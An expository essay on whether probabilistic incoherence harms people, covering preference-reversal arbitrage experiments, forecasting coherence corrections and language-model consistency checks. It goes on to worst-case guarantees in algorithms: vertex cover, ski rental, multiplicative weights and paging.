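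In October 2011, one of the three reviewers also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, of which only one seemed worth a closer look. Its participants placed hypothetical bets as if two events together were more likely than one of them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found the same mistake in 1983 with real money. Arkes and colleagues think these two studies come closest to showing that incoherence leaves people worse off.

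In Tversky and Kahneman's bet, a die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled 20 times. The player picks a sequence and wins $25 if it appears. Most people preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, perhaps because it contains more green. But the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does, and sometimes without it. The chances are about 12.5% for RGRRR and 8.1% for GRGRRR, so choosing the longer sequence costs the player about $1.10 on average, even without a chain of trades.

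Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or tested for them, found nothing, and been unable to publish. Only four of the 1,036 articles tested for a cost at all, so the total overstates how much evidence there is. The reviewers picked out those four from titles and abstracts, so they could have missed a cost reported only in the body of an article.

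### Losing money to an experimenter

The four studies all concern preference reversals. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used these two bets in a well-known experiment in 1971:

- The P bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The P bet and the $ bet have almost the same expected value, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, so they rank the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing.

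Arkes and colleagues explain how a trader could exploit this. Suppose a woman with $2 would choose ticket A over ticket B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. The trader sells her B for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. She then swaps B for A, which she prefers. He buys A from her for $3, which clears the debt. She now has no ticket and no money, and has lost the $2 difference between her two prices.

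The experimenters made trades of this kind with their participants, a procedure known as arbitrage. Arkes and colleagues summarise the results:

- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 after at most two trades. In a group with no limit on the number of trades, the count fell from 55 to 1 after three.
- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, began with a reversal rate of 33%. It fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage and to below 5% after the ninth.
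- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of their 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.
- Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) did not make reversals any rarer, but they were uncommon to begin with. The average cost of each one fell by 39%.

These results could mean that incoherence is nearly harmless, since most participants caught on after a few trades, while the tea drinker in the thought experiment keeps trading until his money runs out. They could also support the norm, since people gave up their incoherence once it started to cost them money. The two readings are compatible, because participants did lose money, but only briefly, as people dislike losing it. However, the experimenters created these losses, so we can't infer from the results how often people suffer them elsewhere.

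The lesson did carry over to other choices. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Cherry and colleagues found fewer reversals even in hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. Their participants may have recognised a mistake once someone pointed it out, or they may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

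It is also unclear whether people ended up with preferences that suited them better. In *Rationality spillovers*, the main change was that participants lowered their prices for the $ bet. The woman with the two tickets could protect herself by lowering her price for B, but she could also keep her prices and start choosing B over A. Either change would eliminate the trader's profit, so she cannot tell from her losses which of her answers was wrong.

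### Markets without a trader

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments reveal much about everyday markets. They argue that outside the laboratory, people usually meet such an obvious money pump only in a confidence trick. People avoid these tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

Some errors in ordinary markets have no consequences. Suppose a mug sells for $5 at an auction, and a woman who values it at only $3 bids $4. She has bid too much, but she doesn't get the mug, so she loses nothing and has no reason to bid less next time. If she had bid $6, she would have paid $5 for a mug worth $3 to her and might have learned from it. Loomes and colleagues think the most credible hypothesis is that market experience corrects only the errors that lead someone to make a bad trade or miss a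 good one.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In an experiment with repeated markets and no arbitrage, this gap shrank over time, but preference reversals did not fade. An earlier experiment by James Cox and David Grether had found that reversals became much rarer over five repeated auctions. But bids there also drifted towards the previous market price, which can reduce reversals even if nobody's preferences have become more consistent.

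In a third experiment, which Arkes and colleagues describe, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the $ bet but put a higher price on the P bet. So there is good evidence that people learn from quick and obvious losses, but much less evidence that markets in general teach them to be coherent.

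### Economists and prostate cancer

Incoherence could also harm people without any trader exploiting them, if incoherent people tend to have less accurate beliefs. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for such a link at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. Their interviewer approached men who looked at least 40 and asked them about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Of the 133 who took part, 92% were economists.

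To measure consistency, the interviewer told each man that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have prostate cancer. Each man then estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. Twice as many men test positive as have cancer, so the first answer should be half the second. Answers of 10% and 20% are consistent, and so are 50% and 100%. Only 24 men got the ratio exactly right.

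To measure accuracy, the interviewer asked about two other probabilities, a man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Among the 125 men who answered all the necessary questions, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, which Arkes and colleagues describe as "precisely zero". The two men with the least accurate beliefs were both perfectly consistent.

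Berg and colleagues calculate that a sample of this size had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third. That makes a strong link unlikely. But the same method gives only about a 20% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, so they could easily have missed a weak one.

The survey compares different people, so it does not show what would happen if one person corrected an inconsistency. Suppose a man answers 45% and 60% to the two questions about the test. The nearest pair of answers in the right ratio is 33% and 66%, which is much closer to the published estimates of 34% and 68%. Moving to the nearest consistent pair would bring any inconsistent man closer to the published estimates, because they are themselves in the right ratio. If the man in this example instead kept his 45% and raised his other answer to 90%, he would be just as consistent but less accurate than before.

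Berg and colleagues used separate questions for the two measures so that neither would depend on the other by construction. They also tried a measure of accuracy based on all the beliefs they had asked about, and still found no positive correlation. This is good evidence that checking economists' answers for consistency doesn't identify the best-informed ones, but it is not evidence against correcting inconsistent answers.

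Inconsistency didn't predict who had taken the PSA test either. But the men's beliefs about the risks were only weakly related to that decision. Just 46 of 128 said they had weighed the pros and cons, while 58% of all respondents said a doctor had influenced them. If people mostly do what their doctors recommend, the coherence and accuracy of their own beliefs will make little difference to how they fare.

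### Does inconsistency pay?

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, report that inconsistent people did better. They asked 881 people in Canada to make 40 choices between a smaller payment and a larger, later one, and 32 choices involving gambles. They counted someone as time-inconsistent if her willingness to wait depended on when the wait began. For example, she might take $65 today over $78 in a year, but prefer $78 in two years to $65 in one. By this test, 758 of the 881 were inconsistent at least once.

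The researchers then calculated what each person's 72 choices were worth, discounting later payments at 5% a year. The choices of time-inconsistent people were worth $213 more on average than those of consistent people. This is a large gap, since the highest and lowest totals in the experiment differed by $1,159.

Patience probably explains much of it. The table compares three imaginary people who each make ten of the choices. In five, the earlier payment is $65 today, and in the other five it is $65 in a year. Waiting another year adds 5%, 20%, 50%, 100% or 200%. The table gives values in today's money, using the researchers' discount rate.

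| | Five choices starting today | Five choices starting in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never waits | $325 | $310 | $635 |
| Waits only if the wait starts in a year | $325 | $516 | $841 |
| Always waits | $542 | $516 | $1,058 |

The second person's choices are inconsistent but worth $206 more than the first person's. The third person is perfectly consistent and does better than either. An inconsistent person who is patient only some of the time can still do better than someone who never is. Berg and colleagues say that consistent people got less because most of them were consistently impatient or averse to risk. Their statistical controls included risk taking, income, debt and success at school, but no separate measure of patience.

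A person who took $65 today might also have needed the money right away, perhaps to pay the rent tomorrow. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, suggests that researchers distinguish between following the rules of rationality and achieving one's goals. The payoffs in this study are meant to measure how well people achieved their goals, but they are calculated with the researchers' discount rate. Someone with rent due may have achieved her own goal by taking the smaller sum.

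The study also reports that people who violated expected utility theory got $112 more on average, or $56 more after allowing for the extra risks they took. But many of these people may not have violated it. Suppose someone prefers $60 for certain to an even chance of $120 or nothing, but prefers an even chance of $80 or $40 to $60 for certain. She avoids one risk and seeks another, which Berg and colleagues count as a violation unless there is evidence that she is indifferent to risk. However, the axioms allow utility to rise with money in any pattern. If $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 have utilities of 0, 40, 50, 62 and 90, the first gamble has an expected utility of 45 and the second 51, compared with 50 for the certain $60, so both choices maximise expected utility. The researchers counted 553 people as violators, 422 of them because of this pair of questions.

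### Consistency and wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known evidence on the other side. It tested whether people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had, on average, 15–19% more household wealth.

Choi and colleagues had each participant make 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one, with a computer drawing a new budget at random each time. Suppose a participant can have up to 100 blue tokens or 50 red ones in one round, so that she gives up two blue tokens for each red one, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In each round she could have chosen the other round's combination and had tokens left over. No utility function fits both choices if more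 tokens are always better.

Such choices can be wasteful. If each account is equally likely to be the one that pays, taking 40 blue and 30 red in the first round would have given her an even chance of 40 or 30 tokens, instead of 20 or 40. But a perfectly consistent person can also choose badly. A man who always puts everything into the blue account, whatever its price, gets a perfect score for consistency and has an even chance of receiving nothing.

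The link with wealth holds after controlling for current income, education and family structure, and Choi and colleagues found that it hardly changed when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test. They conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that "influences important real-world outcomes".

"Influences" implies causation, but the study did not make anyone more consistent to see whether they became richer. People who pay attention and are comfortable with numbers might score well and also manage their money well. Wealth might also help people concentrate on a tedious task. Even if the ability does make people richer, the benefit might come from understanding a budget rather than from avoiding contradictions, in which case teaching people to remove contradictions from their choices would do little for their savings.

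This result conflicts with the prostate survey less than it might seem. Both studies measured people's consistency without changing it, but they used different tasks and compared it with different outcomes. General carefulness could easily affect 25 decisions about tokens and a lifetime of saving, but not the answers to two questions about a medical test.

### Correcting forecasts

Forecasting provides a more direct test because researchers can adjust incoherent forecasts and score both versions. Suppose one of three candidates will get a job, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Subtracting 1/15 from each gives the nearest coherent set and improves her Brier score by about 0.013, whoever gets the job. The theorem on linear improvement implies that this improvement is certain, but it is small. Large gains require either badly incoherent forecasts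 or another source of information.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 American presidential election. Many of the estimates concerned combinations of events, such as a candidate winning one state but losing another, where it is easy to be incoherent. The researchers looked for coherent probabilities close to the estimates, and gave more weight to people who seemed more credible, for instance because their estimates were less incoherent. The resulting probabilities were more accurate than a simple average.

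In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked forecasters extra, logically related questions to check their coherence. The researchers then corrected each forecaster's answers and gave more weight to the more coherent forecasters. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average.

Correcting forecasts and weighting forecasters provide different kinds of evidence. When researchers correct a forecast, they change nothing else about it, so any improvement is an effect of the correction. When they give more weight to coherent forecasters, they rely on a correlation between coherence and accuracy. That can be very useful to someone combining many opinions before the outcomes are known. But weighting doesn't make any forecaster more coherent, so the gain from it doesn't show how much an individual would improve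 by trying to be more coherent.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, made each analyst's probabilities coherent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error in the probability judgements by 61%. Averaging usually helps even when everyone is coherent, because individual errors partly cancel out, so the 61% doesn't measure how much incoherence had reduced the analysts' accuracy.

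These corrections also add little work for the forecasters, because a computer makes them afterwards. The forecasters therefore don't face the tradeoff that Thorstad describes, in which an agent has to adopt a less accurate way of thinking to become more coherent. Someone still has to work out how the questions are related, which is easy for three candidates and much harder for half a million estimates.

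### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can ask a language model far more related questions than they can ask a person. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that GPT-4, when forecasting sports records, sometimes predicted that a record would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. The paper also found that a chess engine could give very different evaluations of positions that were equivalent by symmetry. These inconsistencies had not stopped the engine from playing better than any human.

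*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an arbitrageur could make by trading against a model's forecasts. Forecasters that were more consistent by such measures tended to be more accurate, as judged by their Brier scores on questions whose answers were already known.

This finding is useful because a consistency check gives a result immediately, while the accuracy of a forecast about 2028 can't be measured until then. But it is again a correlation across forecasters. A more capable model may be both more consistent and better informed, without either causing the other. The correlation could also weaken if developers started training models to pass the checks. A model that answered 50% to every question would always pass a check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, but its forecasts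 would be worthless.

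## How can one measure the distance to an optimum one cannot compute?

Judging how good a consistent forecaster is requires comparing her results with the best possible ones, which a bounded agent does not know. An agent who already knew them would not need a method. Computer scientists address this by proving a limit that the best result cannot beat and comparing the method's result with that limit.

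The house seller's guarantee of half the best offer worked this way, with the $40,000 maximum as the limit. When the aim is to keep a cost down, the limit is a floor that the lowest possible cost cannot go below. If a builder charges $150 for a job and the materials alone cost $100, his price is at most 1.5 times the lowest possible price, whatever that is.

### Cameras in a museum

Suppose a museum wants to install as few cameras as possible at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a camera at at least one end. Mathematicians call the junctions vertices, the corridors edges, and a set of vertices that touches every edge a vertex cover. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard.

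A fast method that finds a fairly small cover, though not always the smallest, has two steps:

1. Choose any corridor with no camera at either end, and put cameras at both ends.
2. Repeat until every corridor has a camera at one end or the other.

The chosen corridors never share a junction, because each had no camera at either end when the museum chose it. No camera can therefore serve two of them, so every arrangement needs at least one camera for each chosen corridor. If the museum chose 20 corridors, it has installed 40 cameras, and the best arrangement has at least 20. *An approximation algorithm for the total cover problem* (2010) gives the general argument in a few lines and calls it well known.

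A method's approximation ratio is the worst-case ratio of the cost of its solution to the cost of the best one. The argument shows that this method's ratio is at most 2. The ratio is exactly 2, because the method uses two cameras in a museum with a single corridor, where one would be enough.

The floor can also help the museum judge its result. Suppose five corridors run in a line through six junctions, A to F. If the museum chooses AB, CD and EF, it puts a camera at every junction. It can then go through the junctions in order and remove any camera whose corridors all have another camera at the far end. This leaves three cameras, at B, D and F. The three chosen corridors share no junctions, so each needs its own camera and no arrangement can use fewer than three. The museum therefore knows that its arrangement is optimal, without having searched for the optimum.

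At other times the floor is too low to help much. If three corridors form a triangle, the method chooses one and installs two cameras. Two is the minimum, but the floor is only one, so the museum can conclude only that it has used at most twice as many cameras as necessary. Proving a ratio below 2 for vertex cover requires a higher floor than the number of chosen corridors.

*Advanced Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same point about a travelling salesman who has to visit several towns and return home. His route must be at least as long as the shortest network of roads that connects all the towns, and he can visit them all by driving along each road in that network twice. That route is at most twice as long as the shortest one. But if eleven towns lie a mile apart along a straight road, the network is 10 miles long and the shortest route is 20, which is already twice the lower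 bound. Proving a ratio below 2 therefore requires a different lower bound. Nicos Christofides found one in 1976 by pairing off some of the towns, and lowered the ratio to 1.5.

### Renting or buying skis

The museum has all the information it needs and lacks only computing time, whereas a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10 lacks information, because she doesn't know how long her season will last. She may tire of skiing or break a leg, which are the examples in *Competitive Analysis* (2006), a set of MIT teaching notes.

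Someone who knew the length of the season would rent throughout if it was shorter than ten days and buy on the first day if it was longer. He would therefore pay $1 per day of the season or $10 in total, whichever is less. The competitive ratio of the skier's rule is the highest ratio of her cost to his across all season lengths.

Suppose she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. If the season ends within nine days, she pays the same as he does. If it lasts longer, she pays $9 + $10 = $19 and he pays $10, so her competitive ratio is 1.9. This is called the break-even rule because she buys on the day her total rent would otherwise reach the price of the skis.

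Any other rule that doesn't involve chance also sets a number of days to rent before buying. Such a rule does worst when the season ends on the day she buys, because she then uses her purchase for only one day.

| Days she rents before buying | Length of worst season | She pays | He pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | $10 | $1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 days | $14 | $5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 10 days | $19 | $10 | 1.9 |
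| 14 | 15 days | $24 | $10 | 2.4 |

In general, if she rents for *k* days and the season ends on the day she buys, she pays *k* + 10. If *k* is 9 or less, he pays *k* + 1, and the ratio is

(*k* + 10)/(*k* + 1) = 1 + 9/(*k* + 1),

which is smallest when *k* = 9. If *k* is 10 or more, he pays $10 and she pays at least $20, so the ratio is at least 2. If she never buys, her cost can grow without limit while his stays at $10. The break-even rule is therefore the best rule that doesn't involve chance. For skis that cost *D* times the daily rent, its ratio is 2 − 1/*D*, as Ziegler, in *Design & Analysis of Algorithms*, also states.

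### Deciding by chance

The skier can do better by choosing at random when to buy. A fixed rule does worst when the season ends on the day she buys, but no single season length is the worst for every day she might choose. Ziegler suggests tossing a coin. With these prices, she could rent for nine days before buying if it lands heads, and for six if it lands tails. If the season lasts ten days or more, she pays $19 or $16, an average of $17.50. That is 1.75 times the best possible cost, and no shorter season gives a higher average ratio.

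*The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives the best probabilities to use. Here she should buy on the first day with a probability of about 6%, rising gradually to about 15% for the tenth day. Her average cost is then about 1.535 times the best possible cost, however long the season lasts. If the skis cost much more than a day's rental, the ratio would be closer to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

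To see why no other use of chance can improve on 1.535, suppose that each day of skiing has a one in ten chance of being the last. On any morning, the season will then last another ten days on average, counting that day, so renting for the rest of it costs $10 on average, the same as buying. Every sensible rule therefore costs $10 on average, whether or not it involves chance. Someone who knew the length of the season would pay only about $6.51 on average, because he would save money in the short seasons. The ratio is 10/6.51, or about 1.535. A rule that guaranteed a lower ratio for every season would have to cost less than $10 on average here, and no rule does.

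However, a random rule's guarantee holds only on average. The skier has a 6% chance of buying on the first day, and if the season ends that afternoon, she has paid ten times what she needed to. If the season lasts five days, she has about a 37% chance of paying at least twice the best possible cost, which never happens under the break-even rule. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) studies how much of the average improvement a skier must give up to keep such chances small. If she wants no chance of paying more than twice the best possible cost, the break-even rule is optimal.

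The guarantee also assumes that the season's length doesn't depend on her random choices. This is reasonable if snow determines when the season ends, but might not be if a landlord watches whether she buys before deciding whether to close the slopes.

Extra information can lower the ratio. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* also considers a skier who knows the average length of a season. If skis cost 100 times the daily rent and seasons last 20 days on average, its formula gives a ratio of about 1.14, compared with 1.58 for a skier who has no records to consult.

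### Learning which expert to follow

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes a problem in which the agent has to act many times. Every morning a trader predicts whether a share will rise or fall that day, and she loses $1 if she is wrong. Before deciding, she hears the predictions of several experts, who may or may not be reliable. She makes no assumptions about how the price moves, and it might even move in whatever way hurts her most.

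She can't count on being right most of the time under these conditions, because all the experts may predict badly. But she can try to do almost as well as the best of them. Her regret is how many more mistakes she makes than the expert who turns out to have made the fewest.

The problem is easy if she knows that one of the experts is never wrong. Each day she can follow the majority of those who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever she is wrong, at least half of them are wrong too, and she stops listening to those. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) shows that with ten experts, she will make at most three mistakes.

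Usually every expert makes mistakes, so this method would leave her with nobody to follow. She can instead trust an expert a little less after each mistake, which is the idea behind the multiplicative weights update:

1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
2. Each morning, choose an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow that expert's prediction.
3. Each evening, multiply the weight of every expert who was wrong by e^(−η), where η (eta) is a positive number called the learning rate.

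If η is 0.136, for example, each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by about 0.873, so five mistakes cut it roughly in half. If losses can be anything between 0 and 1, she multiplies the weight by e^(−η × loss) instead.

Chance matters here for the same reason as in the skier's problem. Suppose there are two experts, one who always predicts a rise and one who always predicts a fall. If the trader's rule doesn't involve chance, the price could move opposite to her prediction every day, while the better expert would be wrong on at most half the days. So no rule without chance can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Always following the weighted majority comes close to that factor of 2 when there are many mistakes.

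With *N* experts and *T* days, the multiplicative weights update guarantees that

expected regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof follows the total weight of all the experts, which starts at *N*:

- Let *p* be the share of the weight that belongs to experts who are wrong on a given day. This is also the trader's chance of being wrong. At the end of the day, the total weight is multiplied by 1 − *p* + *p*e^(−η). By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, this factor is at most e^(−η*p* + η²/8).
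- Let *M* be the number of mistakes she can expect to make, which is the sum of these daily chances. After *T* days, the total weight is at most *N*e^(−η*M* + η²*T*/8). If she expects to make many mistakes, the total must have become very small.
- If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, that expert's weight is e^(−η*m*). This is part of the total, so the total cannot be smaller.

Putting the last two facts together gives

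e^(−η*m*) ≤ *N*e^(−η*M* + η²*T*/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *M* − *m* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8, as claimed.

In this proof, the best expert's weight serves as the lower bound. The trader doesn't need to know which expert is best, because the argument holds for every expert.

The two terms in the bound pull the learning rate in opposite directions. If η is too small, she takes too long to abandon bad experts. If it is too large, she abandons good ones after a little bad luck. The best choice is η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), which makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of at most

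√((*T* ln *N*)/2).

With 10 experts and 1,000 days, the bound is about 34 mistakes, or 0.034 a day. If the best expert is wrong 200 times, the trader can expect to be wrong at most 234 times. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound for a learner who averages the experts' predictions, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for a learner who, like the trader, chooses among them at random.

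If she has four times as many days, the bound on her total regret doubles, so the bound on her regret per day halves. With 1,000 experts instead of 10, the bound on total regret rises only from 34 to about 59, but she has to update 1,000 weights every evening, which matters if her computing time is limited.

Unlike the guarantees for logical inductors, this one applies at a specified time, after exactly 1,000 days. If she doesn't know how long she will be trading, she can lower the learning rate as time passes, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound on her regret is then about 68 mistakes after 1,000 days. If she knows beforehand that the best expert will make only 20 mistakes, another choice of learning rate guarantees a regret of at most about 12.

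### Who the agent is competing with

These three guarantees compare the agent with different standards. The museum's guarantee compares its cameras with the smallest possible arrangement, which someone with enough computing time could find. The skier's guarantee compares her with someone who knows the future, so no amount of thinking could let her do as well.

The trader's rival also has the benefit of hindsight, but must follow a single expert on all 1,000 days. This can be a weak standard. Suppose one expert is right only on odd days and another only on even days, so each makes 500 mistakes. With only these two experts, the trader's guarantee allows her about 519 mistakes, but anyone who noticed the pattern could make none by alternating between them. She could add this strategy to her list as a third expert if she thought of it beforehand.

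Regret also takes the actual sequence of prices as given. If the trader's own purchases move the price, following a different expert might have led to different prices, and that expert might have made more or fewer mistakes at those prices. Even with low regret, she might then have done much better by following someone else from the start.

It also matters whether the gap is measured as a ratio, as in the museum's and the skier's guarantees, or as a difference, as in regret. Thirty-four extra mistakes are hardly noticeable if the best expert makes 500, but serious if the best expert makes 5. A ratio of 2 matters little to a museum that buys two cameras instead of one, but much more to one that buys 2,000 instead of 1,000.

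### Knowing when to stop looking

A proof that no method can do better is also useful advice. Once the skier has found the break-even rule, she needn't look for a deterministic rule with a lower competitive ratio. A faster computer wouldn't help her either, because she lacks information about the future, which computing power cannot supply. Weinberg (2022) points out in *Online Algorithms* that such proofs don't depend on unproved assumptions about what computers can do quickly.

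The trader is in a similar position. Suppose the share price is as unpredictable as a coin toss and all ten experts are guessing. Over 1,000 days she will make 500 mistakes on average, whatever method she uses. So will each expert, but the luckiest of the ten will average only about 476. An average regret of about 24 is therefore unavoidable, while her method guarantees a regret of at most 34. The gap narrows in relative terms as the numbers of experts and days grow. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) notes that the method's bound is the best possible in that limit.

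For vertex cover, a museum with unlimited computing time could always find the best arrangement. Any limit must therefore apply to fast methods and assume that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Khot (2019), in *On the Proof of the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture*, explains that for many of these problems, even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard, which is called hardness of approximation.

Such proofs usually describe two kinds of case that are hard to tell apart. Among museums with 1,000 junctions, for example, 510 cameras are enough for the first kind, while the second kind needs at least 990. A method with an approximation ratio of 1.9 would use at most 1.9 × 510 = 969 cameras in the first kind and at least 990 in the second, so one could tell them apart by counting the cameras. If telling them apart is NP-hard, so is achieving a ratio of 1.9. A method with a ratio of 2 might use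 1,000 cameras in either kind, so the argument doesn't rule it out.

Subhash Khot and Oded Regev proved in 2008 that telling such cases apart is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, is true. This holds even when one of the two numbers is arbitrarily close to half the junctions and the other to all of them. The result, which *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization with Predictions* (2024) restates, implies that no fast method can achieve any fixed ratio below 2 if the conjecture is true. In a unique game, each rule links two variables, and the value of either one determines what the other must be. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice of values satisfies almost all the rules from games in which every choice violates almost all of them.

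Progress was slower without the conjecture. In 2005, Dinur and Safra's *On the hardness of approximating vertex cover* proved that achieving a ratio below about 1.36 is NP-hard. Work completed in 2018 raised this to √2, or about 1.41. *Vertex Cover between √2 and 2* (2026), which describes the position in August 2026, adds that the best known fast method has a ratio slightly below 2 that approaches 2 as the number of vertices grows, so half a century of research had barely improved on the method with the cameras.

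In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. The index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a separate proof that any fixed ratio below 2 for vertex cover is NP-hard. The release included a version of the first proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was "pretty sure" the conjecture had been proved, but thought no human yet understood the proof. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and corrected fourteen others, and that mathematicians had not yet fully confirmed the results.

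For the museum, not much depends on whether the proofs are right. If they are, looking for a fast method with a ratio of 1.9 is hopeless, assuming NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Even if they are wrong, experts have failed to find such a method for fifty years. But advice based on an unproved assumption can turn out to be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that later in October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another long-accepted assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. If that disproof is correct, some methods that researchers had given up looking for may exist.

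A hardness result is also about the whole set of possible floor plans, and this museum's may be easier than most. For instance, if every closed loop contains an even number of corridors, fast methods can find the smallest arrangement exactly. So a hardness result is a reason for the museum to stop looking for a better guarantee that holds for every floor plan, but it might still look for a better arrangement for its own.

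### Guarantees without credences

None of these agents needs credences, coherent or not. The museum needs a floor plan, the skier needs two prices, and the trader needs to know how many experts there are and which were wrong each day. The woman with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could use all three methods, and every guarantee would still hold. Two of the methods use probabilities, but these specify how a randomising device should behave and don't have to match anyone's beliefs about the season or the share price.

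The trader's weights resemble credences. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) treats the starting weights as a prior, the credences held before any evidence arrives, and the updated weights as the credences held afterwards. Multiplying an expert's weight by 0.873 for each mistake is what a Bayesian would do if she thought the best expert was right on about 53% of days and didn't know which expert that was. But the trader need not believe this. She worked out 0.873 from the number of experts and the number of days, and her guarantee holds however often the best expert is right.

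The skier's break-even rule minimises expected cost for someone with a credence of 0.95 that the season will last nine days and 0.05 that it will last a thousand. Wald's theorem leads one to expect that an undominated policy will minimise expected cost under some credences. But the skier can follow the rule without holding these odd credences.

Coherence does not secure the guarantee on its own either. A skier with coherent credences who is confident of a long season will buy skis on the first morning. If she breaks her leg that afternoon, she will have paid ten times as much as she needed to.

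## Do worst-case bounds pick out good algorithms?

A worst-case guarantee helps an agent choose a method only if methods with better guarantees also tend to do better on the problems she has. Sometimes they do. Merge sort, a standard way to put a list in order, needs about 20 million comparisons for a million items, whatever order they start in. Insertion sort needs only about a million if the list is already in order, but it can need 500 billion if it isn't. Someone who doesn't know what lists to expect should choose merge sort, which also has the better worst-case bound.

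Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, lists three goals for the mathematical study of algorithms: predicting their performance, ranking them, and inventing new ones. He thinks worst-case analysis has been tremendously useful for inventing algorithms, but he gives it only a middling grade for ranking them because it leads to good advice on some important problems and bad advice on others.

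### Folders on a desk

Suppose a clerk's desk holds three folders and the rest are in the basement. When she needs a folder that isn't on the desk, she has to fetch it, and if the desk is full she has to make room. Computers face the same problem, known as paging, because their fast memory holds only a small part of their data. The clerk could follow any of these rules when the desk is full:

- Least recently used: take back the folder she has gone longest without using.
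- First in, first out: take back the folder that has been on the desk longest.
- Flush when full: take back everything.

Suppose the desk is empty and she needs the folders in the order A, B, A, C, A, D, A, E, A, F, A. She makes six trips under the first rule, seven under the second and eight under the third. She would have to make at least six under any rule, because she needs six different folders.

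Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan introduced the competitive ratio for problems like this in 1985. *On the Smoothness of Paging Algorithms* (2015) explains that all three rules have the same ratio, which equals the number of folders the desk can hold, and that no deterministic rule has a lower one. If there are four folders, an unlucky clerk might always need the one that isn't on the desk and make a trip every time. Someone who knew the whole sequence would take back the folder whose next use was furthest away, and would make at most one trip for every three requests.

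Although the two rules tie on competitive ratio, the least-recently-used rule dominates flush when full. *Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (2018) points out that on any sequence, flush when full requires a trip whenever the least-recently-used rule does. The competitive ratio also gets worse as the desk gets bigger, which *Resource Augmentation* (2020) describes as very different from what people observe.

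In real computers, the least-recently-used rule typically does better than first in, first out, because programs tend to need again what they have just used. Susanne Albers and colleagues built this tendency into a bound in 2005. Suppose the desk holds *k* folders, and any run of requests that includes *k* + 1 different folders is at least *w* requests long. Then in the long run, as Roughgarden explains, the least-recently-used rule requires trips for at most a fraction

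(*k* − 1)/(*w* − 2)

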